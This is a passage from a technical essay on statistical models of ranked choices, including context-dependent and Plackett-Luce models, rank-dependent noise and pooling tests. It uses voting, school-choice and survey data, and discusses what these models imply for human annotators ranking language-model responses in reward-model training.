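Seshadri and colleagues tested this form on a data set in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The data set has 3,355 choices among 120 photographs. A full CDM would need 14,279 parameters, while a version that gives each photograph a target list and a context list of two numbers each needs only 480. The full model predicted held-out choices better than the softmax rule did, but clearly worse than the low-rank versions. In the fitted lists, a photograph's target and context numbers mostly pointed in opposite directions, so two similar photographs made each other less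 likely to be chosen. This is expected when people are asked to pick the least similar photograph. The result therefore shows that the model can find such a pattern, but not that people penalize near-copies when they look for the best item.

### From single choices to rankings

The contextual repeated selection model, which Seshadri and colleagues introduced in *Learning Rich Rankings*, uses the CDM for every pick in a ranking:

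P(ranking) = P(1 from {1, …, K}) × P(2 from {2, …, K}) × … × P(K−1 from {K−1, K})

Once an item is picked, it no longer affects the scores of the items that remain. The probabilities of all possible rankings still add up to 1, as Ragain and Ugander proved for repeated selection with any choice model. A developer can therefore train the model pick by pick, as with Plackett-Luce.

The next table compares the probability of each order in the a, b, c example with its probability under a Plackett-Luce model that has the same first-pick probabilities.

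| Order | Contextual repeated selection (%) | Plackett-Luce (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| a, c, b | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| b, a, c | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| b, c, a | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| c, a, b | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| c, b, a | 8.6 | 12.4 |

The models differ only on rankings that begin with c, because c is the only item whose removal changes the other scores. Data on first picks alone could not distinguish the models.

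The two models also make different predictions for people who never see c. Under Plackett-Luce, a finishes above b in 35% of cases, whether people rank all three items or only a and b. Under contextual repeated selection, a finishes above b in 39% of full rankings but in 55% of rankings of a and b alone. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as context-independent if ranking a subset gives the same distribution of orders as ranking everything and then crossing out the items outside the subset. Plackett-Luce has this property, but the CDM generally does not.

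Estimating the context terms requires choices from sets of more than one size. If people only choose from {a, b, c}, the CDM can match their choices and still predict any result for a against b. Seshadri and colleagues proved that data from sets of a single size never determine the model's parameters. A developer therefore can't estimate context terms from top picks among four responses, like those Ziegler and colleagues collected, without further assumptions. Full rankings contain choices from sets of different sizes. With four or more items, they are enough if each item comes first in at least one ranking, because the second picks then cover every set with one item missing.

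*Learning Rich Rankings* also gives an upper bound on the expected squared error of the full table. The bound holds if people choose according to the model, the context terms are not too large, and there are enough rankings. It is inversely proportional to the number of rankings, but it grows with the seventh power of the number of items, so doubling the items multiplies it by 128.

Seshadri and colleagues think this reflects a weakness in their proof. In simulations with 6 to 16 items, the error grew only with the square of the number of items. The table grows at the same rate, so the error per entry stayed roughly constant. For the low-rank form, the error grew in proportion to the number of items times the length of the lists.

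These guarantees depend on the number of rankings of the same items. In an election, thousands of voters rank the same candidates, but each prompt in a reward-model data set has its own responses, and often only one person ranks them. That is too little data to estimate a separate context term for every pair of responses, even in low-rank form, so the terms have to be computed from features that responses to different prompts share.

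*DeepHalo* describes a neural network that turns each item's features into a vector and averages these vectors into a summary of the whole set. The network then adjusts each item's vector by an amount that depends on both the summary and the item's own features. One round of adjustment captures the effects of single items on each other. Each further round can add effects of larger groups, such as the joint effect of two extreme options, so the developer can limit the complexity of the context effects by choosing the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that the network predicts choices as well as or better than existing models on several data sets. They present it as a model of single choices, but repeated selection can turn any choice model into a ranking model.

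### Remaining items or earlier picks

In the CDM as described so far, the context of a pick is the set of items still available. It may seem more natural for people to react to what they have already picked. Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023), in *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, took this view of parents who rank schools. They call a model forward-dependent if its context is the items that remain, and backward-dependent if its context is the items already picked.

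Surprisingly, the two forms are equivalent. At any stage of a ranking, every item other than x is either still available or already picked. The forward score of x is

r(x) + Σ u(x, z) over the remaining items

Add the terms for the items already picked, and subtract them again:

r(x) + Σ u(x, z) over all other items − Σ u(x, z) over the picked items

The first two parts stay fixed during the ranking, so together they form a new base score. The remaining part is a sum over earlier picks with every sign reversed. The result is a backward model that gives exactly the same probabilities at every pick. Applying the same step again restores the original forward model.

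In the example, the forward description starts from base scores of 1.0 for a and 0.8 for b, and c's presence lowers a by 0.6 and raises b by 0.2. The backward description starts from base scores of 0.4 and 1.0, and picking c raises a by 0.6 and lowers b by 0.2. A psychologist might call the forward version a contrast effect and the backward version a change of mind. A researcher cannot tell the two descriptions apart from rankings of a, b and c, however many they collect.

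Data from people who never see c can help distinguish the forward model from the backward model. If a response that an annotator never saw counts as neither remaining nor picked, the forward model predicts that a beats b 55% of the time, and the backward model predicts 35%. This difference doesn't arise in the proof, which treats every item outside the remaining set as picked.

The proof by Awadelkarim and colleagues uses plain sums, but the utility they state for their school model divides the sum by the number of items in the context. With that division, the equivalence fails in general when there are four or more items.

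Suppose there are four items, a to d, and the only context term is u(a, d) = −0.6. In the forward model with division, d lowers a's score by 0.2 at the first pick, when three other items are available. The reduction grows to 0.3 once either b or c has been picked, and to 0.6 once both have. A backward model can match the first two picks by lowering a's base score by 0.2 and subtracting another 0.1 after either b or c is picked. But after both are picked, it averages the two effects and still subtracts only 0.1, so a's score is 0.3 below its original value instead of 0.6.

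With three items, there are enough free parameters that the problem doesn't show. For longer rankings, a developer who divides by the size of the context has to choose between the two forms, because their predictions differ. With division, each remaining item matters more as the set shrinks in the forward form, while each earlier pick matters less as the list grows in the backward form.

### Sushi, ballots and smaller surveys

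*Learning Rich Rankings* compares the low-rank model with Plackett-Luce by fitting both to four-fifths of each data set and testing them on the rest. The sushi data contain 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten types of sushi. The ballots come from three Irish constituencies in 2002, where about 138,000 voters in total ranked as many candidates as they liked. PREF-SOC is a collection of ten smaller data sets containing 5,116 complete rankings in total. The figures below are the average penalty per held-out ranking, so lower is better.

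| Data | Items | Plackett-Luce | Context lists of 1 number | Context lists of 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 14.24 | 13.94 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North | 12 | 8.36 | 8.18 | 7.59 |
| Dublin West | 9 | 6.36 | 6.27 | 5.86 |
| Meath | 14 | 8.46 | 8.23 | 7.56 |
| PREF-SOC | up to 10 | 5.52 | 5.53 | 5.54 |

For sushi, random guessing would give a penalty of 15.10. Plackett-Luce lowers this by 0.86 and the best context model lowers it by 1.63, so the context model gives a typical held-out ranking a bit more than twice the probability that Plackett-Luce does. The gains on the ballots are similar in size, and all the gains are many times larger than their standard errors of about 0.02.

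With ten items and lists of eight numbers, the low-rank form uses 160 parameters to describe a table of 90 entries. But there is plenty of data, because the same ten items appear in every ranking.

On PREF-SOC the context terms did not help at all, but this does not show that the picks follow Plackett-Luce, because the rankings had some structure that the CDM missed when it worked from the top down. Ragain and Ugander also tested a model in which a person's attention wanders at random among the remaining items, and the probability of each pick is the share of time spent on that item. This model reduced the penalty on PREF-SOC from 5.52 to 5.20. The CDM itself did better when they built the rankings from the worst item up, with a penalty of 5.17 compared with 5.59 for the softmax rule in the same direction.

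Unsurprisingly, the gains on the ballots came mostly from the places just below first. All voters in a constituency choose their first candidate from the same list, so a single set of scores can match any pattern of first picks. Context terms can improve predictions of first picks only by accounting for later picks that the base scores would otherwise have to fit too.

Voters' third picks were also easier to predict than their fourth, even though fewer candidates were left by then. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. The context terms would then give a candidate a higher score once the voter has ranked others from the same party.

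That explanation doesn't require voters to change their opinion of a candidate while filling in the ballot. A voter with a fixed loyalty to one party would produce the same pattern, and the comparison did not include a mixture of Plackett-Luce types that could represent such loyalties. The model also improved predictions, from 12.2 to 9.8, for search-engine results, which were ranked by algorithms. A better fit shows that earlier picks help to predict later ones, but not that they cause them.

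### Kindergarten applications in San Francisco

Families in San Francisco apply for kindergarten by ranking programs, some of which are at the same school. Awadelkarim and colleagues trained their models on the lists of 5,115 households from 2017–18 and tested them on the lists of 4,329 households from the following year. The training lists had an average of about ten programs, out of 154 available, and the test lists about seven.

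Their baseline was a Plackett-Luce model with known facts about each family and program. These included the distance from home, whether an older sibling attended the school, whether the program taught in the family's home language, and how well the school performed. The context-dependent version added an average effect of the programs already on the list:

score = base score + known facts + (1/|A|) × Σ u(x, z)

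where A is the set of earlier picks and |A| is their number. The researchers used lists of ten numbers for each program, which meant 3,080 extra parameters instead of the 23,562 in a full table.

The context model did no better than the baseline at the first choice, because a family that has not yet picked anything has no context. From the second choice on, it predicted the lists much better than the baseline, giving higher probabilities to the actual choices and more often ranking the family's next choice as the most likely. Its lead at the second and third choices was largest for families who had put a special education or language program first.

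To find out which earlier picks mattered, Awadelkarim and colleagues limited the context to the first few programs on each list. Using only the first choice gave a considerable improvement at every later position, although using all the earlier picks worked best. Unlike the ordinary CDM, the restricted version uses some information about order, since the program in first place affects every later pick while the one in second place may have no effect.

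When the researchers grouped the fitted context terms by type of program, they found positive effects between programs of the same type, most clearly in special education. Once a family had listed one special education program, it was much more likely to list others. The most obvious explanation is that the child needed special education, a need the data did not record. The family presumably knew this before making the list, so the first choice revealed the need rather than creating it. An annotator's first pick can likewise reveal a lasting preference for brevity.

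A nested logit is a standard model that puts similar options into groups and lets the options in each group share some of their random noise. Awadelkarim and colleagues sorted the programs into seven groups, such as general education, special education and Spanish. Their nested logit was only slightly better than the baseline, even though programs of the same type attracted the same families.

This is because when an item leaves the set, the nested logit redistributes its probability among the remaining options, with more going to those in the same group. If a special education program had a 0.5% chance of coming first, removing it frees only half a percentage point. The CDM, by contrast, can raise the scores of the whole group by any amount, however unlikely the first pick was.

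The nested logit also draws new noise at each pick in this analysis. If it drew the noise once and used it to sort the whole list, a special education program in first place would suggest that the family valued the whole group highly. Other special education programs would then become more likely at the next place, even without a context effect. Awadelkarim and colleagues did not test this version. They also left out the mixed logit, a standard way to model differences in taste, because it had performed much like the ordinary logit in earlier studies of school choice. Their results therefore show that a family's earlier choices help predict its later ones, but not how much of this a model of steady differences between families could explain.

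### Separate scores for each position

Awadelkarim and colleagues also tried models that change with the position in the list rather than with the programs already on it. The rank-stratified model has ten sets of parameters, one for the first choice, another for the second, and so on. Each set has its own base scores and weights for distance, siblings and the other facts.

Fitting each set separately would leave too little data for the lower positions, because many lists are short. The researchers therefore added a penalty for differences between neighboring positions:

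penalty = λ × Σ (parameters at position i − parameters at position i − 1)²

The sum runs over all the parameters and over positions 2 to 10. A large λ pushes each parameter towards the same value at every position, which gives back the ordinary model, while a small λ lets the values differ. The value of λ was chosen by testing different options on held-out parts of the training data.

Stratifying helped mainly at the first choice, because the parameters for that choice no longer had to fit the later picks too. The advantage faded quickly further down the list, where the context model without stratification did far better than the stratified baseline. Combining the two approaches gave only a modest improvement over the context model alone. The programs a family had already listed were much more useful for predicting its next pick than the position of that pick in the list.

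The fitted weights still changed with position. Most moved towards zero further down the list, so distance, siblings and the other facts had less influence on later choices. Families may have taken less care over those choices, or the model may have been less certain because it had less data. A few weights did not fit this pattern. Most notably, among families from neighborhoods with low test scores, the weight on the share of pupils who qualified for free or cheaper lunches became more negative further down the list. A general increase in noise cannot explain that change, because it would shrink every weight in the same proportion.

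## Models in which noise changes down the ranking

Most of the weights in the San Francisco school model moved towards zero further down the list, as they would if families' later choices were more random. An older model allows only for rank-dependent noise, a change in the randomness of picks between the top and the bottom of a ranking. Each item keeps the same score throughout, but each pick has its own scale, which multiplies all the scores. A smaller scale makes the pick more random.

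For K responses in the order 1, 2, …, K, the likelihood is

P(ranking) = exp[σ₁r(1)] / (exp[σ₁r(1)] + … + exp[σ₁r(K)]) × exp[σ₂r(2)] / (exp[σ₂r(2)] + … + exp[σ₂r(K)]) × …

with one factor for each of the K − 1 picks. Here r(1) is the score of the response in first place, and σ₂ is the scale at the second pick. By convention σ₁ is 1, because doubling every score and halving every scale would change nothing. If all the other scales are also 1, the model is Plackett-Luce. A scale of 0 makes a pick completely random, and halving a scale has the same effect as doubling the spread of the noise.

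Suppose that responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that the scale at the second pick is 0.5. If A is picked first, B and C compete with scaled scores of 0.5 and 0, so B wins 62% of the time instead of 73%. From this pick alone, a model that ignores the scale would estimate the gap between B and C as 0.5 instead of 1. With many such rankings, fitting Plackett-Luce to both picks gives scores of about 1.58, 0.60 and 0. The order is right, and the gap between A and B is almost right because it depends mainly on first picks, but the gap between B and C is 40% too small.

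This correction needs far fewer parameters than the context-dependent model (CDM). For rankings of nine items, it adds only seven scales to Plackett-Luce. The scales can be the same for every prompt, so a developer can estimate them even if each set of responses was ranked only once. Unlike a context term, however, a scale cannot change which remaining response is most likely to come next.

### Deciding how many ranks to keep

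Economists and marketing researchers have long used Plackett-Luce with scores that depend on known features of each option. They call it the rank-ordered logit, or the exploded logit because it "explodes" one ranking into several choices. In 1982, Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin warned that people may not rank their less preferred options according to their real preferences, which would bias the estimates towards zero. They suggested using only the first few ranks and proposed several rules for choosing how many, according to van Dijk's thesis *Essays on Finite Mixture Models*.

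One of their rules uses a pooling test. The researcher fits the model once with the same coefficients at every pick, and again with separate coefficients for each pick. The second version always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits better than chance would explain. The test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood with separate coefficients − log-likelihood with common coefficients)

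If the coefficients are the same at all Q picks, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (Q − 1) × d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of coefficients. An unusually large value for that distribution is a reason not to pool the picks.

Hausman and Ruud (1987) introduced the scales in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*. In rankings of mobile phones, they found that the coefficients shrank as they included more ranks. They estimated a scale for each rank along with the coefficients, but in the end they too relied on only the first few ranks.

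A pooling test can also fail for reasons other than noise. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, analyzed a postal survey that asked 475 physicians to rank eight kinds of life support by how likely they would be to withdraw each one, starting with the most likely. The survey yielded 413 usable rankings, about half with ties. The researchers fitted one set of scores to the top four places and another to the places below. The test clearly rejected equal scores, with a statistic of 74.3, where anything above 14 would have been significant at the 5% level.

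But the standard deviation of the scores fell by only about 5%, from 0.810 in the upper ranks to 0.767 in the lower ones. The simplest description of the change is that physicians became more willing to withdraw antibiotics, relative to the other treatments, at the later stage. A common scale cannot represent that, because it changes all the differences between scores in the same proportion.

Allison and Christakis also mention in a footnote that differences between people can make the scores appear to change even when no individual's scores do. In the earlier example with three detailed responses and one brief one, the brief response wins some first picks but never a second or third, so its weight falls to zero after the first pick. A pooling test with enough rankings would reject equal scores, even though every annotator has fixed tastes.

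### People who can rank only their top few

A scale for each rank assumes that everyone becomes noisier at the same rate. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, assume instead that people differ in how many items they can rank. Someone in class k picks the top k items according to Plackett-Luce and puts the rest in a random order:

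P(ranking | class k) = (the first k factors of Plackett-Luce) × 1 / (K − k)!

With four items and k = 1, for example, the three items below first place have six possible orders, each with probability 1/6. Since the researcher doesn't know anyone's class, the probability of a ranking is an average over the classes, weighted by their shares of the population. The researcher estimates these shares together with the scores.

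A version of this work in Van Dijk's thesis simulates 1,000 people ranking four items and repeats the simulation 10,000 times. In each simulation, 30% of people could rank only their favorite, 30% their top two, and 40% all four. Plackett-Luce shrank almost all the coefficients, in one case by 56%. Using only first picks removed the bias but made the estimates less precise. The class model had almost no bias and was more precise than first picks alone. For one coefficient with a true value of 1, the typical error was 0.22 with Plackett-Luce, 0.14 with first picks and 0.12 with the class model.

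The thesis also applies the model to a survey in which 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. One coefficient measured how much more a student liked a platform they already owned. It was 1.78 when estimated from first picks, 0.97 from full rankings under Plackett-Luce, and 1.71 with the class model. By the model's estimate, 52% of the students could rank all six platforms, 27% could only choose their favorite, and 21% ranked completely at random. If that is right, keeping only first picks doesn't remove all the noise, because about a fifth of those picks are random too.

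The students' playing time gives some support for these classes. Those in the class that could rank everything spent an average of 4.6 hours a week on games, compared with 2.5 hours for those who ranked at random. But the model gives all students the same tastes, apart from the effects of ownership and playing time, so a student who firmly prefers an unpopular platform can look like one who ranks at random. If applied to annotators, the same model could misclassify those with minority tastes as careless.

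### Later choices with less noise

In a best-worst task, people name the best and worst of a set of options. Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, analyzed best-worst answers from a national survey about hair care. They found larger coefficients in later choices than in earlier ones, the opposite of the usual result for rankings. Coefficients were also larger when people chose the worst option than when they chose the best, which suggests that people were surer of what they disliked than of what they liked. Most people seemed to pick the worst option first.

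The task may explain the difference. In a ranking from the top down, later picks are also lower picks, so people have to separate middling or unfamiliar options after the easy choice. In a best-worst task, both choices concern an extreme. By the second choice, the person has read the whole set, has one fewer option to consider, and has had little time to get tired. Later choices might therefore be clearer in general, but harder comparisons could hide this effect in rankings.

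If people know what they like most and least, a ranking could be reliable at both ends and noisy in the middle. Van Dijk's thesis describes an extension of the class model in which some people know their top few items and their least favorite, and order the rest at random. A developer who assumes that reliability falls steadily from first place to last would give too little weight to last place in such rankings.

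### Consistent rankings that look noisy

All these studies treat a change in the coefficients as information about how people rank. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, show that the coefficients can also shrink when everyone ranks with perfect consistency, simply because the noise doesn't follow a Gumbel distribution. Everyone in their simulations sorts the options once instead of picking repeatedly, so nobody can be more careless at the second pick.

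One of their cases is simple enough to work out exactly. Three options, A, B and C, have values 1/2, 1/4 and 0, and the noise for each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. Out of every 96 people, the average number who produce each order is as follows.

| Order | People out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 44 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

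B comes first 25 times and C comes first 7 times, so under the softmax rule the gap between their scores is ln(25/7), or 1.27. Among the 64 people who put A first, B beats C by 44 to 20, which gives a gap of ln(44/20), or 0.79. Each person drew all their noise before ranking anything, but a researcher who assumed Gumbel noise would conclude that the second pick was about 60% noisier than the first.

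The gap shrinks because first place is harder to win. To come first, B or C usually needs a large upward draw to beat A, and C needs a larger one than B does. Uniform noise has an upper limit, so C is at a greater disadvantage than in a contest with B alone. With Gumbel noise, as in the alarm-clock example, the odds between B and C would be the same in both contests.

Normal noise has a similar effect. When the true scores are 2.22, 1.11 and 0 and the normal noise has the same variance as the standard Gumbel, the estimates for the top two options are 2.33 and 1.30 from first picks, and 1.97 and 0.95 from full rankings.

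In a larger experiment, Yan and Yoo simulated people ranking five options with three features each, and fitted the model with a scale for each rank. The table shows the average estimated scales over 10,000 samples of 500 people, and how often a pooling test at the 5% level rejected equal coefficients across all four picks. The last row uses a mixture of two normal distributions, which has two peaks.

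| True noise | Scale at pick 2 | Pick 3 | Pick 4 | Test rejects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 5 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 94 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 95 |
| Uniform | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 96 |
| Two-peaked | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 100 |

With any noise other than Gumbel, the scales fall at every pick, as they would if people were losing concentration. Yan and Yoo also found this in a more realistic setting, where they simulated 1,195 rankings of four electricity suppliers using preferences estimated from a real survey. The pooling test rejected equal coefficients in about 99% or more of samples for every kind of noise except Gumbel.

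The drift was larger when the differences in value were small compared with the noise. This is a concern for ranked feedback because Ouyang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, and pairwise data would not reveal the problem.

Yan and Yoo conclude that the pooling test works better as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) than as a test of whether people rank consistently. They chose noise that was independent and equally spread for every option, to show how small a departure from the model is enough to fail the test. Real data can also depart from the model because the noise isn't independent across options, which happens if people's tastes differ or if some options share a feature that the model leaves out.

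### Rankings reanalyzed with normal noise

How a developer should respond to the drift depends on its cause. If annotators are careless lower down the ranking, their later picks contain less information. If they are consistent but the noise isn't Gumbel, the formula is wrong, but the later picks are still good data and shouldn't be thrown away.

One way to test for real carelessness is to replace the Gumbel noise with another distribution and see whether the scales still fall. Nair, Bhat and colleagues did this with normal noise in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*. Their rank-ordered probit assumes that people draw noise once for each item and then sort the items by the result. They then added a scale for each rank, as Hausman and Ruud had done for the logit.

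Nair and colleagues first reanalyzed the rankings by the 91 Dutch students. With Gumbel noise, the scale was significantly below 1, at the 10% level, at three of the four later picks. With normal noise, none of the scales differed significantly from 1. They take this as strong evidence that the problem was the model and not the students. That seems too confident for a sample of 91, especially as the estimated scales were still below 1 at every later pick. But the result does weaken the case that many of the students could not rank the platforms, because the class model also relies on Gumbel noise.

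Their second data set came from a 2002 survey in Hong Kong and contains 903 rankings of four hypothetical minibuses by minibus operators. Here the scales fell significantly even with normal noise, although much less than with Gumbel noise. This is better evidence that lower picks can be less reliable, and it suggests that the usual model exaggerates the problem. Differences between the operators could still be the cause.

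Wrongly assuming normal noise can also mislead researchers. When Nair and colleagues simulated rankings with Gumbel noise, the coefficients of a probit model, which assumes normal noise, grew as they included more ranks. A researcher could therefore overlook a real loss of reliability in later picks, or conclude that those picks are clearer when they are not.

The same kind of error can make people look surer about the worst option. Under Plackett-Luce, the weakest of the four responses with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 comes last about seven times as often as the strongest. The softmax rule with inverted weights, a common model of worst choices, predicts only four times as often. To match the Plackett-Luce rankings, its coefficient would have to be 1.4 times as large as for best choices, even though the annotators were no surer about the worst response than the best. Dyachenko and colleagues found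 both normal and Gumbel noise plausible for their survey, so the shape of the noise might account for part of their result.

The physicians' rankings are harder to explain with the shape of the noise alone. Their scores shrank by only about 5%, less than in any of Yan and Yoo's simulations without Gumbel noise, and the main change was in the relative position of antibiotics. Differences between physicians or a context effect would fit that pattern better.

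For the mobile phones, Hausman and Ruud also tried a method that does not assume a particular shape of noise, though it works only for features measured on a continuous scale. According to Yan and Yoo, it gave some evidence that the coefficients stayed the same at different depths, which would suggest that the noise assumption caused at least some of the shrinkage. Yan and Yoo later developed methods of this kind for ranked data in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (2019). If estimates from such a method still change with the number of ranks, a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise cannot be the reason.

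## How annotators build a ranking, compared with voters and parents

The strongest evidence that later picks depend on earlier ones comes from Irish voters and San Francisco families, whose task differs somewhat from that of annotators. Voters and families mostly start with their favorite and work down, and their first choice reveals a lot about them. They rank in order to elect candidates or get a school place, and many have firm views before they see the form. The results apply to people paid to rank a language model's responses only to the extent that the same is true of them.

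### Working down from the best

An Irish voter can stop ranking at any point, and a San Francisco family lists only a small share of the programs available. Neither has to rank the options they dislike, so it is natural to start with the best. An annotator usually has to place every response, including the worst, and can do so in any order.

People use many strategies when they have this freedom. In a situational judgment test, they read about a difficult situation and rank several written responses to it, which is close to an annotator's task. In *Situational judgment test validity*, participants were asked to describe their thinking. Some ranked from best to worst, and others from worst to best. Some chose the best and worst responses first and then filled in the middle. Others compared two responses at a time, and some guessed.

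In *A comparison of a traditional ranking-task and a drag-and-drop ranking task*, most participants chose a place, such as first or ninth, and then decided which item belonged there. Fewer started with an item and looked for its place. This gives some support to the idea that people build a ranking as a series of picks, but not that they pick from top to bottom.

The annotation tool and the instructions can favor one ranking strategy. For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), six crowd workers ranked 13 model-written answers to each of 50 instructions by dragging them into order. The researchers told the workers to read the answers and then rank them from best to worst, as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. *Baby Bear* (2024) builds rankings from choices of the best and worst items, so annotators settle the extremes first. In *Aligning Large Language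 Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators score each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing them side by side.

Whether an annotator ranks from best to worst or from worst to best affects the probabilities of the rankings, even if the annotator's tastes never change. Suppose responses a, b and c have weights 8, 1 and 1. An annotator who picks the best response first puts b on top with probability 1/10 and then prefers a to c with probability 8/9, so the order b, a, c has probability 0.089. An annotator who removes the worst response first uses the inverted weights, 1/8, 1 and 1, and removes c with probability 8/17 and then a rather than b with probability 1/9, so the same order has probability 0.052.

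Another annotator might insert the responses one at a time. This annotator starts with a, puts b above or below it, then compares c with the lowest response and moves c up as long as it wins. The table shows the three procedures, with Bradley-Terry odds for each comparison in the last column.

| Order | Best first | Worst first | Inserting a, then b, then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.444 |
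| a, c, b | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.395 |
| b, a, c | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.099 |
| c, a, b | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| b, c, a | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| c, b, a | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.006 |

The odds for each pair are the same whether the annotator starts with the best response or the worst. Response a ranks above b in eight rankings out of nine, and above c equally often, while b and c are equally likely to rank above each other. The all-pairs loss therefore recovers the right weights from either procedure. When rankings are built from the bottom, the Plackett-Luce loss estimates the weight of a as about 7.8 instead of 8, which hardly matters.

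But the direction matters a great deal when looking for dependence between picks. Among rankings that begin with b, the odds that a ranks above c are 8 to 1 if the annotator started from the top, but only 16 to 9 if they started from the bottom. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the annotator started from the top would conclude that picking b had greatly reduced the appeal of a. With insertion, the odds are 16 to 1, and across all rankings a finishes above c 94% of the time instead of 89%.

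Mollica and Tardella (2018), in *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the constrained Extended Plackett-Luce model*, estimate the order in which people fill the places in a ranking, along with the weights. They allow only orders in which each step fills the highest or the lowest place still open, because people often have a clearer idea of what they like most and least than of the middle. For nine items, this leaves 256 possible orders instead of 362,880.

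However, the model uses the same weights at every step, whether it is filling a high place or a low one. If people choose the best item first and the worst one next, the model therefore predicts that a strong favorite that misses first place is the item most likely to come last. That might describe a politician people either love or hate, but it is a poor description of a good response that narrowly lost to a better one.

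Sorting separate scores keeps one pick from affecting the next, but the scores can depend on the order in which annotators read the items. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) examines people who score items one after another and whose early scores are poorly calibrated. With eight or more items, sorting the scores reverses a fixed share of the pairs for some true orders, even if the scores contain no noise.

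The choice between dragging and typing seems to matter less. Genter, García Trejo and Nichols (2022), in *Drag-and-Drop Versus Numeric Entry Options*, surveyed 1,293 US Census Bureau employees, who ranked six job tasks by how much time they spent on each. Half, chosen at random, dragged the tasks into order, and the other half typed a number beside each. The two groups gave similar rankings and took about the same time.

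Dragging can hide careless answers, though. The software recorded a complete ranking as soon as someone moved one task, so a ranking of six tasks might reflect only one deliberate choice. In the dragging group, 17 rankings exactly matched the order shown on the screen, compared with six in the typing group. The researchers had shuffled the tasks for each person, so only about one careful ranking in 720 would match the displayed order, or about one per group. In the typing group, 16% of people left a blank, repeated a number or used one outside the range. Some of them may have meant that two tasks were tied, which dragging did not allow.

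### What a first pick reveals

A family's or voter's first choice is often strong evidence of a lasting need or loyalty. An annotator's first pick is usually less revealing, because annotators work from shared guidelines and some developers select them for agreement, as OpenAI did.

Guidelines are less effective on matters of taste. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research that found diverging preferences on more than 30% of examples, for systematic reasons rather than by chance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews evidence that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic.

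Annotators can also interpret the wording of the guidelines differently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful," which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so checking whether annotators repeat their earlier answers will not reveal the difference.

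Training that leads most annotators to share a preference makes this source of dependence rarer but does not remove it. In the earlier example with two short responses and two long ones, annotators give a weight of 4 to each response of the length they prefer and 1 to each of the others. Suppose 90% of annotators now prefer brevity, instead of half. If a short response comes first, the other short one comes second 65% of the time, almost the same as the 67% for someone who definitely prefers brevity. But if a long response comes first, as it does in 26% of rankings, the other long one comes second 28% of the time, compared with 11% for someone who definitely prefers brevity. The difference is larger here because a long first pick makes it more likely that the annotator belongs to the minority who prefer long responses.

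Carelessness has a similar effect. An annotator who ranks a weak response first is more likely to have ranked at random, so the rest of their ranking is less reliable too.

Some differences between annotators cancel out in a ranking. In one of the data sets that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half. Strict annotators who mark every response down by the same amount produce the same order as lenient ones. Differences in what annotators value do not cancel out this way.

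### What the list is for

A family's list is partly a plan for getting a place. If the first three programs on it are all oversubscribed, the fourth matters only when all three turn the child down, and a child turned down by all three may well be turned down by another popular program too. The family then has a reason to list a safer program fourth, even if they like it less. Each entry can therefore depend on the ones above it, although the family's opinion of every program stays the same. Under some assignment rules, families gain nothing by departing from their true order, but they may not know or believe this.

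Irish voters who want their party to win as many seats as possible also have a reason to rank all its candidates together. Each constituency elects several members, and a lower preference counts only after a higher-ranked candidate has won a seat or been eliminated.

Annotators are not affected by which response ranks highest, so they have no reason to hedge. They also have little reason to want variety. If they are asked to judge how good each response is, two responses that make the same good point deserve equal credit for it. This would change if annotators thought of the ranking as a list for someone to read, like a page of search results, where a second item is more useful if it adds something new.

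Annotators do have interests of their own. The instructions in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* told crowd workers that the researchers would check their answers before approving them and before letting the workers qualify for the next task. This gives workers a reason to rank as they expect the checker would, which hides differences in taste. If they earn a fixed amount per task, they also have a reason to hurry, especially in the middle of a ranking of 13 answers, where mistakes are hard to spot. Neither incentive would cause a worker's earlier picks to change how good another response seems.

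### How stable the judgements are

Context effects change judgements, so it matters how firm annotators' judgements are. Wu tested how well people keep track of which responses they chose. Fifty participants each saw 20 pairs of short responses to a conversation and picked the better of each pair. For four of the pairs, participants then saw a page with only the response they had rejected, presented as their choice, and were asked to justify choosing it.

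Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 people missed all four swaps. Some participants justified their choice with details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it in choices between photographs of faces.

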